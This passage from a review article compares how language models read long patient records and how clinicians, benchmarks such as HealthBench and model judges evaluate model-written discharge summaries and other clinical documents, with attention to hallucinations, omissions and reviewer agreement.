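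The written instructions account for most of the agent's overall lead. But in the longest records, the instructions helped the repeated-search version very little, and the agent stayed well ahead. Those records exceed 541,000 characters, or about 135,000 tokens at four characters per token. Some may not have fitted into the model's context window, which would have lowered the whole-record score. These figures are also uncertain because they come from only ten patients.

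The agent's errors were about as frequent as disagreements between the experts (12.2% and 13.6% of questions), but they were more often serious. A senior blood specialist judged 57.8% of the agent's errors clinically significant, compared with 18.8% of the experts' disagreements.

Moll and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Myers and colleagues, who found that RAG and full-context prompting performed equally well on questions about hospital patients when the input reached 128,000 tokens.

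*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a perfect search of patient records could improve models' answers. The researchers wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. Each of 17 models answered every question three times, once with only the facts needed, once with all the records from that day, and once with the patient's full history up to that point. The full histories averaged 30,800 tokens and included 479 laboratory tests.

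Every model did worse with the full history than with the selected facts, by 14.5 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. It therefore got about 21% of the questions wrong even when given the right facts, and about another 10% because it had to find them itself.

Most models still did slightly better with the full history than with that day's records alone. The clearest exception was MedGemma 1.5 4B, which scored 48.1% with the day's records and 41.3% with the full history.

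Xiang and colleagues also compared ways of reading the full history, using three Qwen3.5 models:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Only the facts needed | 75.1% | – |
| Agent that searches repeatedly | 64.2% | 35,786 |
| Whole history | 59.6% | 30,951 |
| RAG, one search | 58.9% | 4,308 |
| Summary updated every seven days of the record | 57.9% | 61,968 |

RAG was almost as accurate as reading the whole history and used one-seventh of the tokens. But its search was 16 points worse than a perfect search would have been. It also lacked the keyword search and reranking that AlMannaa and colleagues used, which may be why RAG did no better than reading the whole history. Giving extra weight to recent notes barely changed the overall result, but it lowered accuracy on questions that depended on older events from 56.8% to 54.5%.

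The updated summary is the method closest to clinical writing, and it scored 51.7% on those same questions, about five points below reading the whole history. Each new summary leaves out details before anyone knows the next question, so a detail that looks unimportant in week 12 can be gone by week 30. Hospital notes have the same weakness when each doctor summarises the previous doctor's summary.

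### When the record does not fit

Some results that look like a failure to cope with long records come from a context window that is too small. In Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, 14 open-weight models answered 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had undergone screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer. The models received each patient's whole record, between 1,420 and 26,739 tokens, with no search step. The researchers compared accuracy on the shortest and longest quarters of the records:

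| Model | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 96.9% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama-Poro-2 70B | 92.6% | 6.2% |

The best models lost only two or three points. Llama-Poro-2, which its developers had adapted to Finnish, almost stopped giving right answers, because it accepts only 8,192 tokens and the longest records exceeded that. A hospital that tried the model on a few patients with short, simple records would have seen over 90% accuracy and missed the problem.

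The high scores of the best models are partly due to the choice of questions. One oncologist answered every question twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% on which her answers differed, which were probably among the hardest. The quarters also contain different patients, so length may not explain the whole decline. Saukkoriipi and colleagues did not test RAG, so their results don't show whether it would have done better.

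Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *CliCARE* that a longer context helped. Theirs is one of the few studies in which models wrote documents from long records, in this case summaries and treatment recommendations for cancer patients. They gave Qwen3 8B contexts of 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 tokens and compared the results in pairs. On the Chinese records, the 20,000-token version beat the 2,000-token version in 50% of comparisons. It was nearly even with the 8,000-token version, winning 36% and losing 30%.

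This is consistent with the length of the records. The longest third averaged about 9,400 tokens, so a 2,000-token context cut off most of a typical record, while an 8,000-token context held many of them completely. The experiment shows that cutting off a patient's history makes the documents worse. It gives little evidence about how a model performs when it reads 100,000 tokens that all fit in its context.

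A small context window also distorts the averages in Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*. They tested four small models on 100 synthetic patient histories, written as conversations and based on MIMIC records. The histories averaged about 35,000 tokens. The researchers compared five ways of supplying them:

- the whole history, or as much of it as fitted
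- only the most recent admissions
- passages found by a search
- short facts that another model had extracted beforehand, also found by a search
- a mixture of passages and facts

All except the whole history had a limit of 7,000 tokens. On questions that the history could answer, the mixture averaged 63.1% and the whole history 44.8%, which looks like a decisive win for selection. The results for each model tell a different story:

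| Model | Context window (tokens) | Answerable: whole history | Answerable: mixture | False premise: whole history | False premise: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 128,000 | 63.3% | 65.4% | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128,000 | 52.1% | 54.1% | 12.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32,000 | 56.9% | 65.8% | 16.8% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 7.0% | 66.9% | 17.1% | 47.6% |

The mixture was only about two points better for the two models whose context windows could hold every history. Most histories were too long for Qwen3, so part of each was cut. Mistral produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received the whole history, and each failure counted as a wrong answer.

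When given only the latest admissions, GLM-4 answered 83.8% of questions correctly if the evidence came from the last few admissions, but only 39.8% if it came from more than 20 admissions back. With the mixture, it answered 59.6% of the questions about that older evidence correctly.

### Questions the record cannot answer

The last two columns of the table concern questions with a false premise. Suppose someone asks why the doctors in the invented hospital stay switched the patient from penicillin to doxycycline. They never gave her penicillin, and a good answer would point that out. A model that accepts the premise might reply that she developed a rash, which combines a real fact (her allergy) with an event that didn't happen.

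Of the 1,000 questions, 286 rested on a false premise. Models given the whole history rejected the premise only 12% to 17% of the time. Selecting parts of the history clearly helped on these questions, even for the two models with large context windows. Each false premise is built around admissions that almost fit it, so a model given the whole history always sees something that seems to support the premise.

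But giving models only the extracted facts did not reliably make them reject false premises. With those facts, Qwen3 rejected none of the 143 false premises that concerned several admissions. Mistral did much better, rejecting 62.2% of all the false premises. Accuracy on answerable questions was also a poor predictor of whether a model would reject false premises. GLM-4, given the whole history, answered almost two-thirds of the answerable questions correctly but accepted most of the false premises.

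Another language model graded all these answers, and a second model agreed with it only 78.7% of the time. Akinrele and colleagues did not have clinicians check the grades. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 12% and 31% for GLM-4 is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

This matters for clinical documents because a template can work like a question with a false premise. Many discharge summaries have a heading for follow-up appointments even when the notes mention none. A model that seldom flags a false premise will probably write something under that heading anyway. None of these experiments tested this directly.

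### Stronger models, longer records and whole documents

Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in their records, models, questions and search methods. Giving a model the whole record works badly when the record doesn't fit in its context window or the model is weak. Searching the record for relevant passages works well when one passage contains the answer, and badly when the answer is spread over many notes or the search is crude. Larger models aren't always less affected by irrelevant notes, though. In AlMannaa and colleagues' results on EHRNoteQA, these notes lowered Qwen2.5 32B's performance more than the 7B version's.

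The best models of 2026 are far stronger than any of these. Some find the right passage among near-duplicates almost every time in inputs of more than 500,000 tokens, so irrelevant notes should distract them less. They also benefit less from a search that shortens the input, and a search can still miss the passage that matters. Full-context prompting has therefore probably improved relative to RAG with one search. Agents have probably improved as well, because stronger models choose better searches.

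The direct evidence is thin. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, could predict outcomes, including long hospital stays, from coded hospital data such as diagnoses and laboratory values. GPT-5's F1 score was 66.5% when it received the most recent events that fitted into its input, 64.8% with ordinary RAG and 70.2% with an improved search. The improved search gave extra weight to the earliest and latest events, kept each laboratory test's values together and looked for evidence both for and against the outcome. Search quality therefore still mattered with a strong model, but predicting the future is a different task from reporting what a record contains. The paper's results for Claude Opus 4.5 are identical to those for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so at least one set must be wrong.

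Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the documents it wrote scored as well for long records as for short ones. However, their system first condensed each patient's earlier notes, and even the longest third of the records averaged under 10,000 tokens. On the Chinese records, the scores were also so close to the maximum of 5 that a small decline would have been hard to see.

No known study has compared full-context prompting with RAG in a current frontier model on real records of more than 200,000 tokens. Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on records that long, but without a RAG version. Other medical tests don't provide this evidence either. AlMannaa and colleagues describe LongHealth as synthetic and short. They describe MedOdyssey, whose inputs reach 200,000 tokens, as small and without human validation. LongMedBench covers repeated admissions and long histories, but *CliniCARE-Bench*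 (2026) counts it among the tests that mainly score correct answers and completed tasks.

Nearly all this research is limited because, apart from *CliCARE*, the experiments here score answers to individual questions, while a document contains many answers at once. In the Finnish study, an oncologist reviewed the Llama 3.1 70B responses that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and found clinically significant errors in 48 of the model's 1,664 total responses, or 2.9%. The model answered about nine questions per patient, so this is roughly one such error for every four patients.

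## Clinicians' reviews of generated documents

A clinician has to check a whole discharge summary against the record and judge which errors matter to know whether it is safe to act on. Most published reviews of this kind cover GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). In the two largest comparisons on real hospital stays, doctors rated the model's documents about as highly as those written by other doctors, although the model's documents left out more.

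### How a review works

A careful review has five steps:

1. The researchers draw cases at random, because doctors who choose cases themselves may choose unusual ones.
2. If doctors have written documents for the same patients, the reviewers read both versions without knowing who or what wrote them (blinding).
3. The reviewers compare each statement with the source to find hallucinations and inaccuracies. They then go through the source to find omissions.
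4. They grade how much harm each error could do.
5. At least two reviewers check each document separately, and the researchers measure how often they agree before anyone settles the differences.

Many reviews replace the third step with ratings from 1 to 5. These are quicker but, like the preferences in Google's tests, they don't show how many errors a document contains.

Williams and colleagues drew 100 visits at random from about 202,000 emergency visits in San Francisco and had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summarise each one. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary in ten areas, such as allergies, test results and the plan. The study had no summaries by doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether a doctor would have done better.

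| Summaries with | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| A hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| An omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error | 10% | 33% |

Inaccuracies fell by more than two-thirds from the earlier model to GPT-4, while omissions hardly changed. One reason may be that GPT-4 wrote shorter summaries, with a median of 235 words against 370. Both models have since been superseded.

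Williams and colleagues list 48 hallucinations by GPT-4. In 15 of them, GPT-4 filled gaps left where the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes. These include the worst error in the study, in which GPT-4 turned a migraine into a likely stroke. A model working on complete notes would not have these gaps to fill. Another 11 hallucinations were specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and these could happen in any hospital.

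### Types of error and degrees of harm

The most detailed scheme for classifying errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which has a product that writes clinical notes. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and divided the hallucinations into four types:

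- Fabrication: the source contains nothing of the kind.
- Negation: the note denies a relevant fact.
- Causality: the note gives a cause that the source does not.
- Contextual: the note mixes up unrelated topics.

In the invented hospital stay above, the cardiology appointment is a fabrication. "No known allergies" would be a negation, which Williams and colleagues would call an inaccuracy. "Slow pulse due to pneumonia" would be an error of causality.

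Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 191 hallucinations, 84 were major (44%), compared with 286 of 1,712 omissions (17%). Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but the notes had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

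Other researchers define errors differently. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has seven categories of error, including contradictions within a document and simplifications that make an instruction unsafe. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict definitions count ordinary clinical inference as hallucination. For example, a model's note might be marked wrong for listing "diabetes" because a patient takes insulin, although most doctors would write the same. But the inference could be wrong, and a reader of the note could not tell that nobody had made the diagnosis.

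### Doctors make errors too

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), also from San Francisco, is the best comparison of models and doctors. The researchers randomly chose 100 hospital stays and took the narrative part of each discharge summary, which explains why the patient came in and what happened. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own version from the notes. Two hospital doctors, who didn't know which version was which, checked each pair for errors against all the notes. Primary care and nursing home doctors, who receive such summaries, also rated the summaries' quality.

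| Average per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model's narratives had 60% more errors, and omissions made up most of the difference. Yet the reviewers had no clear preference, and the small gap in overall quality could be due to chance. They found the model's narratives more concise and coherent, which probably made up for the missing information in their overall ratings.

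Some statements marked as hallucinations in the doctors' documents may not be errors, because a reviewer with only the notes can't tell an invented detail from one the doctor knew but nobody had written down. The gap between the doctors and the model may therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

All the stays lasted three to six days, and the researchers excluded any with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. This was much more text than in the emergency study, but only 3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's original million-token window. The results don't show how well the doctors or the model would have handled a two-month stay.

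Doctors also made errors in a British study of primary care. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven doctors invent 70 patient records, each with ten consultations. GPT-4 and a different doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries. In their comments, the raters noted 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's, one of which the rater called a hallucination. These counts are probably low, because commenting was optional and the raters did not check the summaries sentence by sentence.

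Unlike the raters in San Francisco, these raters thought GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to omit something important. They also thought it included too much, agreeing that a summary had no superfluous information in 40.5% of ratings for GPT-4, compared with 91.9% for the doctors. Overall, the doctors scored slightly higher (7.39 against 7.00 out of 10).

The blinding largely failed because raters correctly identified the author 89.8% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores in either direction. The seven doctors who rated the summaries were co-authors of the paper and had also written the records and the human summaries. Shemtob and colleagues did usefully measure the work involved, finding that the doctors took a median of seven minutes just to read a record. A standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten minutes.

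In some other comparisons, doctors wrote clearly better documents than the models did. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.52 for the model's, and 4.50 for patient safety, compared with 4.06. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, which covers summaries of what matters to the patient personally, the human versions were more correct and had fewer unsupported additions.

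### Reviews from 2026

The largest recent comparison comes from a university hospital in Groningen. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o tool built into the hospital's record software. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments, with two clinicians rating each pair. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the doctors' summaries and the model's. The model's summaries were again less complete and more concise, averaging 124 words against the doctors' 204.

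The two reviewers also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care. For 43 of the model's summaries and 13 of the doctors', at least one reviewer said no. Both said no to nine of the model's and none of the doctors'. This difference is larger than the one in total scores, perhaps because so many ratings were at or near the maximum. Mehri and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also have recognised the model's style.

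The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they could not see the patients' records, so an invented cardiology appointment would have looked plausible to them. The study is good evidence of how the summaries read to the next doctor, but it does little to establish whether they were accurate.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with doctors at writing the single sentence that an emergency doctor uses to introduce a patient. Across 99 visits, reviewers gave the model 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the doctors 3.40. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

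The accuracy comparison is probably biased in the model's favor. The reviewers checked both sentences against the same earlier notes the model had received. The emergency doctor had also spoken to the patient, so a true statement in the doctor's sentence could look unsupported. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the two sentences gave different reasons for the visit, but smaller differences of this kind would have remained. Only one reviewer judged each case.

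In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) examined whether doctors would sign summaries written by GPT-4. They developed a prompt on 43 hospital stays in London and tested it on nine others. Doctors would have signed three of the nine summaries as they were and five with minor changes, and they refused one.

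One refusal in nine cases is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from 2% to 43%. The doctors who judged the summaries had also helped write the prompt and chosen the cases from patients they had treated. During development, refusals fell from 47% to 18%, probably partly because the researchers had added the answer "yes, with minor changes". In three of the nine test cases, the doctor would have needed to ask the treating team for information missing from the notes.

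All these models are well behind today's best, and there is some evidence that newer ones invent less. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic records, models including Gemini 3.1 and GPT 5.3 rarely made up clinical findings, though this was a benchmark score and not a review of finished documents. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), blinded physicians rated advice from GPT-5 and other AI systems above physicians' advice, but the task was answering patients' questions after discharge rather than summarising a record.

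Newer models still lose important details. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested how well GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled particular terms in plain-language reports. They failed on "suspicious" in more than half of cases (24 and 27 out of 46), and patients often learn from this word that a finding might be cancer. No known review has had clinicians compare whole documents written by a current frontier model with long patient records.

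### How far reviewers agree

High agreement between reviewers can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two doctors check the same 100 statements and each finds ten errors, but only five of those errors are the same. They agree on 90% of the statements (the five shared errors and the 85 statements both consider correct), even though each doctor missed half of the errors the other found.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The residents in the emergency study agreed on 92% to 96% of their initial judgements, but most of the areas they checked contained no error, so high percentages were to be expected.

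The best study of agreement between clinicians is Deschepper (2026), *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, in which 31 Belgian clinicians all reviewed the same 30 summaries. They answered 61 questions about the layout of each summary and 33 about its content. The median kappa between two clinicians was only 0.36, but the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.945, close to its maximum of 1.

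Deschepper attributes part of this gap to the layout questions, to which nearly everyone answered "yes". The number of reviewers probably explains much of the rest. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of n reviewers has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.36 and n = 31, this comes to 0.946, almost exactly the published figure. The average of 31 clinicians is therefore very reliable, but most studies have one or two reviewers per document, whose verdicts are much less reliable.

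The clinicians disagreed most about medications. In one letter, vitamin D was listed at admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged". Some clinicians counted this as a hallucination and others did not. Hallucinations were also most common for medications, appearing in 7.8% of answers compared with 3.1% for content overall. Missing information was more common, at 15.6%. Even so, the clinicians rated nearly 70% of the summaries good or very good.

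Clinicians also disagree about omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that lists possible omissions for a clinician to confirm. Two clinicians reviewed ten suggestions for each of 25 model-written accounts of a hospital stay. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions, but both confirmed only 71. Still, 24 of the 25 documents had at least one omission that both considered clinically meaningful. Without such a list, reviewers may well have missed some of these, so earlier reviews could have undercounted omissions.

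### One model, several error rates

If 1% of the sentences a model writes contain an error and errors are independent, about 33% of 40-sentence summaries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If one error in ten is serious, about 4% of summaries would contain a serious one (1 − 0.999⁴⁰).

Errors in real documents often cluster, because a difficult case produces several at once. When they do, a smaller share of documents contains errors than this calculation suggests, but each of those documents has more of them.

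The results of Asgari and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. They report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, from 450 notes with an average of 29 sentences. The same counts can also be given per note:

| Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% (of the notes) | 3.45% (of the transcripts) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
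| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Notes with at least one, if errors are independent | 35% | 98% |
| Notes with at least one major error, if independent | 17% | 47% |

The two studies found similar hallucination rates per document, 42% for the emergency summaries and about 35% for the study that reported 1.47%, although they define hallucination differently. The 1.47% is not a per-document rate, so the almost thirtyfold gap between it and the 42% is not a like-for-like comparison.

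The omission rate looks low because the researchers divided the number of omissions by the number of sentences in the transcripts. Much of a consultation is small talk or repetition that no note should include. If they had divided by the number of sentences in the notes, as they did for hallucinations, the rate would have been 13%.

The 450 notes come from 18 experiments and seem to include one set written by clinicians and another that the researchers deliberately filled with errors, so the averages don't describe any one system. With the same model, one method produced 3 hallucinations in 25 notes, while another, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54.

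Even within one study, the count of serious problems can depend on whether reviewers score each error or the whole document. In the San Francisco discharge comparison, six individual errors in the model's 100 narratives had a harm score of 4 or more (possible permanent harm), but only one narrative reached 4 when reviewers scored each as a whole.

### When a review finds no serious errors

A review can find no serious errors even when some generated documents contain them. If the true share of documents with a serious error is p, the chance of finding none in n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate compatible with finding none is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large samples, an approximation known as the rule of three.

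| Documents without a serious error | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

In Rodrigues and Lopes's study, a doctor reviewed Gemini 1.5 Pro's discharge summaries for three cases. Even if all three had been flawless, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 63%. In their experiment with the fewest major omissions, Asgari and colleagues found none in 25 notes, but the true share of notes with a major omission could still be as high as 11%. It may be even higher, because they had adjusted the prompts over several rounds and chose this result from 18 experiments.

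A hospital could use the same formula to plan a test. To support the claim that fewer than one in twenty summaries contain an error that could cause lasting harm, it would need to review at least 59 randomly chosen summaries and find no such errors. This assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 100 documents is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

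### A perfect document or a tired doctor's

People who favor a human comparison point out that the alternative to a model's summary is never perfect. In San Francisco, doctors' narratives averaged 1.82 errors each. Sometimes the alternative is a late summary or none at all, and Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients without a summary were 79% more likely to return to hospital within seven days. The missing summaries may not have caused those returns, since overworked hospitals may both skip summaries and give worse care. But if a hospital rejects every imperfect model, its doctors will still make errors and spend hours writing summaries.

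The case for a stricter standard is that a model's errors are harder to manage. A doctor who writes a summary has usually met the patient and may remember the lung nodule even if it is hard to find in the notes. Doctors' mistakes also vary from one doctor to the next, while a fault in a model can recur in every hospital that uses it. Researchers can also make "as good as a doctor" an easy standard to meet. Asgari and colleagues describe their best error rates as lower than those of humans, but the human rates come from an earlier study with other reviewers. In their own study, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

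For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, the right comparison is between generated documents and those written by doctors, provided that the same reviewers check both against the full record. The San Francisco discharge study comes closest to this, and in it GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the doctors on errors. The absolute error rate matters more to the next doctor, who has to decide how much of the summary to check before acting on it.

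Neither comparison quite matches how hospitals use these tools, because a doctor normally edits the draft. The Groningen researchers turned editing off for the study, but doctors who use the tool in routine care have to review and edit its text. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) took a more realistic approach and compared how much work time-pressed residents needed to improve drafts by a model and by physicians. An editor can delete an invented appointment after a quick check of the notes, but to restore a missing nodule, the editor has to know about it already or reread the record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

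## Whether benchmark scores predict clinical accuracy

Reviews by clinicians are slow and expensive, so a hospital that is choosing a model will probably look at benchmark scores first. The usual reasoning is that the model with the highest medical scores will write the most accurate notes. For this to be true:

1. The score has to measure medical ability, and not something like familiarity with the questions.
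2. That ability has to carry over to writing documents.
3. The ranking has to hold in the buyer's own hospital, with its patients, language and software.

On the available evidence, benchmark scores separate weak models from strong ones fairly well but are a poor basis for choosing among the leading models.

### Changing the questions

Many exam-style tests can no longer rank the leading models. *InclusionMed* (2026) reviewed 388 benchmarks and tested eight models on the eight most promising. It dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models all scored at least 85% on them. MedQA, which also contains faulty questions, has the same problem.

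A high score may also depend on how the questions are written. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested this with 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that would not alter the correct advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the changed cases. The paper also cites earlier work in which models scored highly on exam questions about medical images without seeing the images.

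*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations with a patient. This drop need not mislead a buyer who is comparing models, because their ranking stays the same if they all lose 19 points. A change in the ranking is more serious. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) cites a study that turned MedQA questions into simulated consultations and found that a model's MedQA score did not predict how well it did in them.

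Memorisation, which can also inflate scores, probably had little effect on the NOHARM results. Wu and colleagues published some of the cases and kept the rest private. When they had two models memorise the published cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the models in the benchmark showed this pattern.

Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and described a gap between knowledge and practice, with leading models scoring 84–90% on knowledge tests and 45–69% on practical ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the scores come from different models on different tests with different scales. For example, the 60% they report for OpenAI's HealthBench is the share of available points a model earned, not the share of cases it handled correctly.

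### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as a more realistic alternative to exams. The model has to write the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI made the conversations partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people try to expose models' weaknesses. Physicians wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians contributed and that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

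Each HealthBench criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). GPT-4.1 judges whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible (HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

A rubric for the invented hospital stay above might look like this:

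| Criterion | Points | Does the faulty summary meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the lung nodule and the repeat CT | +8 | No |
| Gives the new bisoprolol dose | +6 | No |
| Mentions the penicillin allergy | +4 | Yes |
| Names the antibiotic and how long to take it | +3 | Yes |
| Includes an appointment that nobody made | −5 | Yes |

The summary earns 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 points out of a possible 21, or about 10%. The missing nodule would barely change an overlap metric, but here it loses more points than anything else. However, a rubric only catches the errors its writer thought of, and a physician who can list the facts a good summary needs can't list everything a model might make up. Without the last line, the invented appointment would lose no points and the score would be 33%.

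Bedi and colleagues also object that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious answers. Such answers suit a chatbot that advises patients on its own better than an assistant that works with a doctor. A discharge summary that mentioned everything, for example, would be hard to use.

HealthBench scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. By November 2026, the eight models in *InclusionMed* had similar HealthBench scores, with a standard deviation of at most 4 points, even though they ranged from flagships to much smaller models.

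HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, came out in April 2026. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model, over-representing the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Some of the tasks involve writing and documentation, and in about a third, doctors were deliberately looking for the model's weaknesses. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

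Outscoring doctors on a benchmark doesn't show that a model is a better doctor. When OpenAI released the first HealthBench, it acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *MDIA* (2026) also points to a possible conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark also sells models.

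### Whether a model can grade like a doctor

Rubric scores are only as good as the model judge. How well judges agree with doctors depends heavily on what they have to decide:

| What the judge decides | Judge and doctors | Doctors with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a plan includes a particular action (Wu and colleagues) | 0.80 (kappa) | 0.78 |
| Whether the record supports a sentence in a model's summary (Garcia and colleagues) | 93% | 85% |
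| Whether a reply meets a HealthBench criterion | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| How good a visit note is, from 1 to 5 (Bedi and colleagues) | 0.31 (intraclass correlation) | 0.46 |

The rows use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The second row is for VeriFact, which checks summaries of hospital stays sentence by sentence. On summaries written by people, agreement fell to 67% both for VeriFact and for human readers.

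Judges do best with narrow questions that have fairly clear answers, such as whether a plan includes a urine culture. The overall quality of a note is partly a matter of taste, and model judges may not agree with each other on broad scores. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which agreement between model judges was 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although each judge was consistent with itself. Each judge seems to have applied its own standard for a 3 or a 4. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, though their rankings might be.

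Disagreement among physicians limits how accurate any judge can appear. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements, nearly always two per case. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. If every criterion has a right answer, and each physician independently gets it right with probability a, then two physicians agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this equal to the observed agreement rate of 0.775 gives a ≈ 0.87, so even a perfect judge would agree with an individual physician only about 87% of the time.

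Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical.

The human standard can be much noisier than this. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), five rheumatologists rated answers to 80 questions from patients. The reliability of a single rating was 0.109, and averaging all five raised it to only 0.379. Even a judge that scored every answer correctly would have a correlation of only about 0.33 (√0.109) with one rheumatologist's ratings. As with the radiology reports for patients, reliability was probably low partly because almost all the ratings were good. Average correctness ratings ranged from 1.23 to 1.98 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

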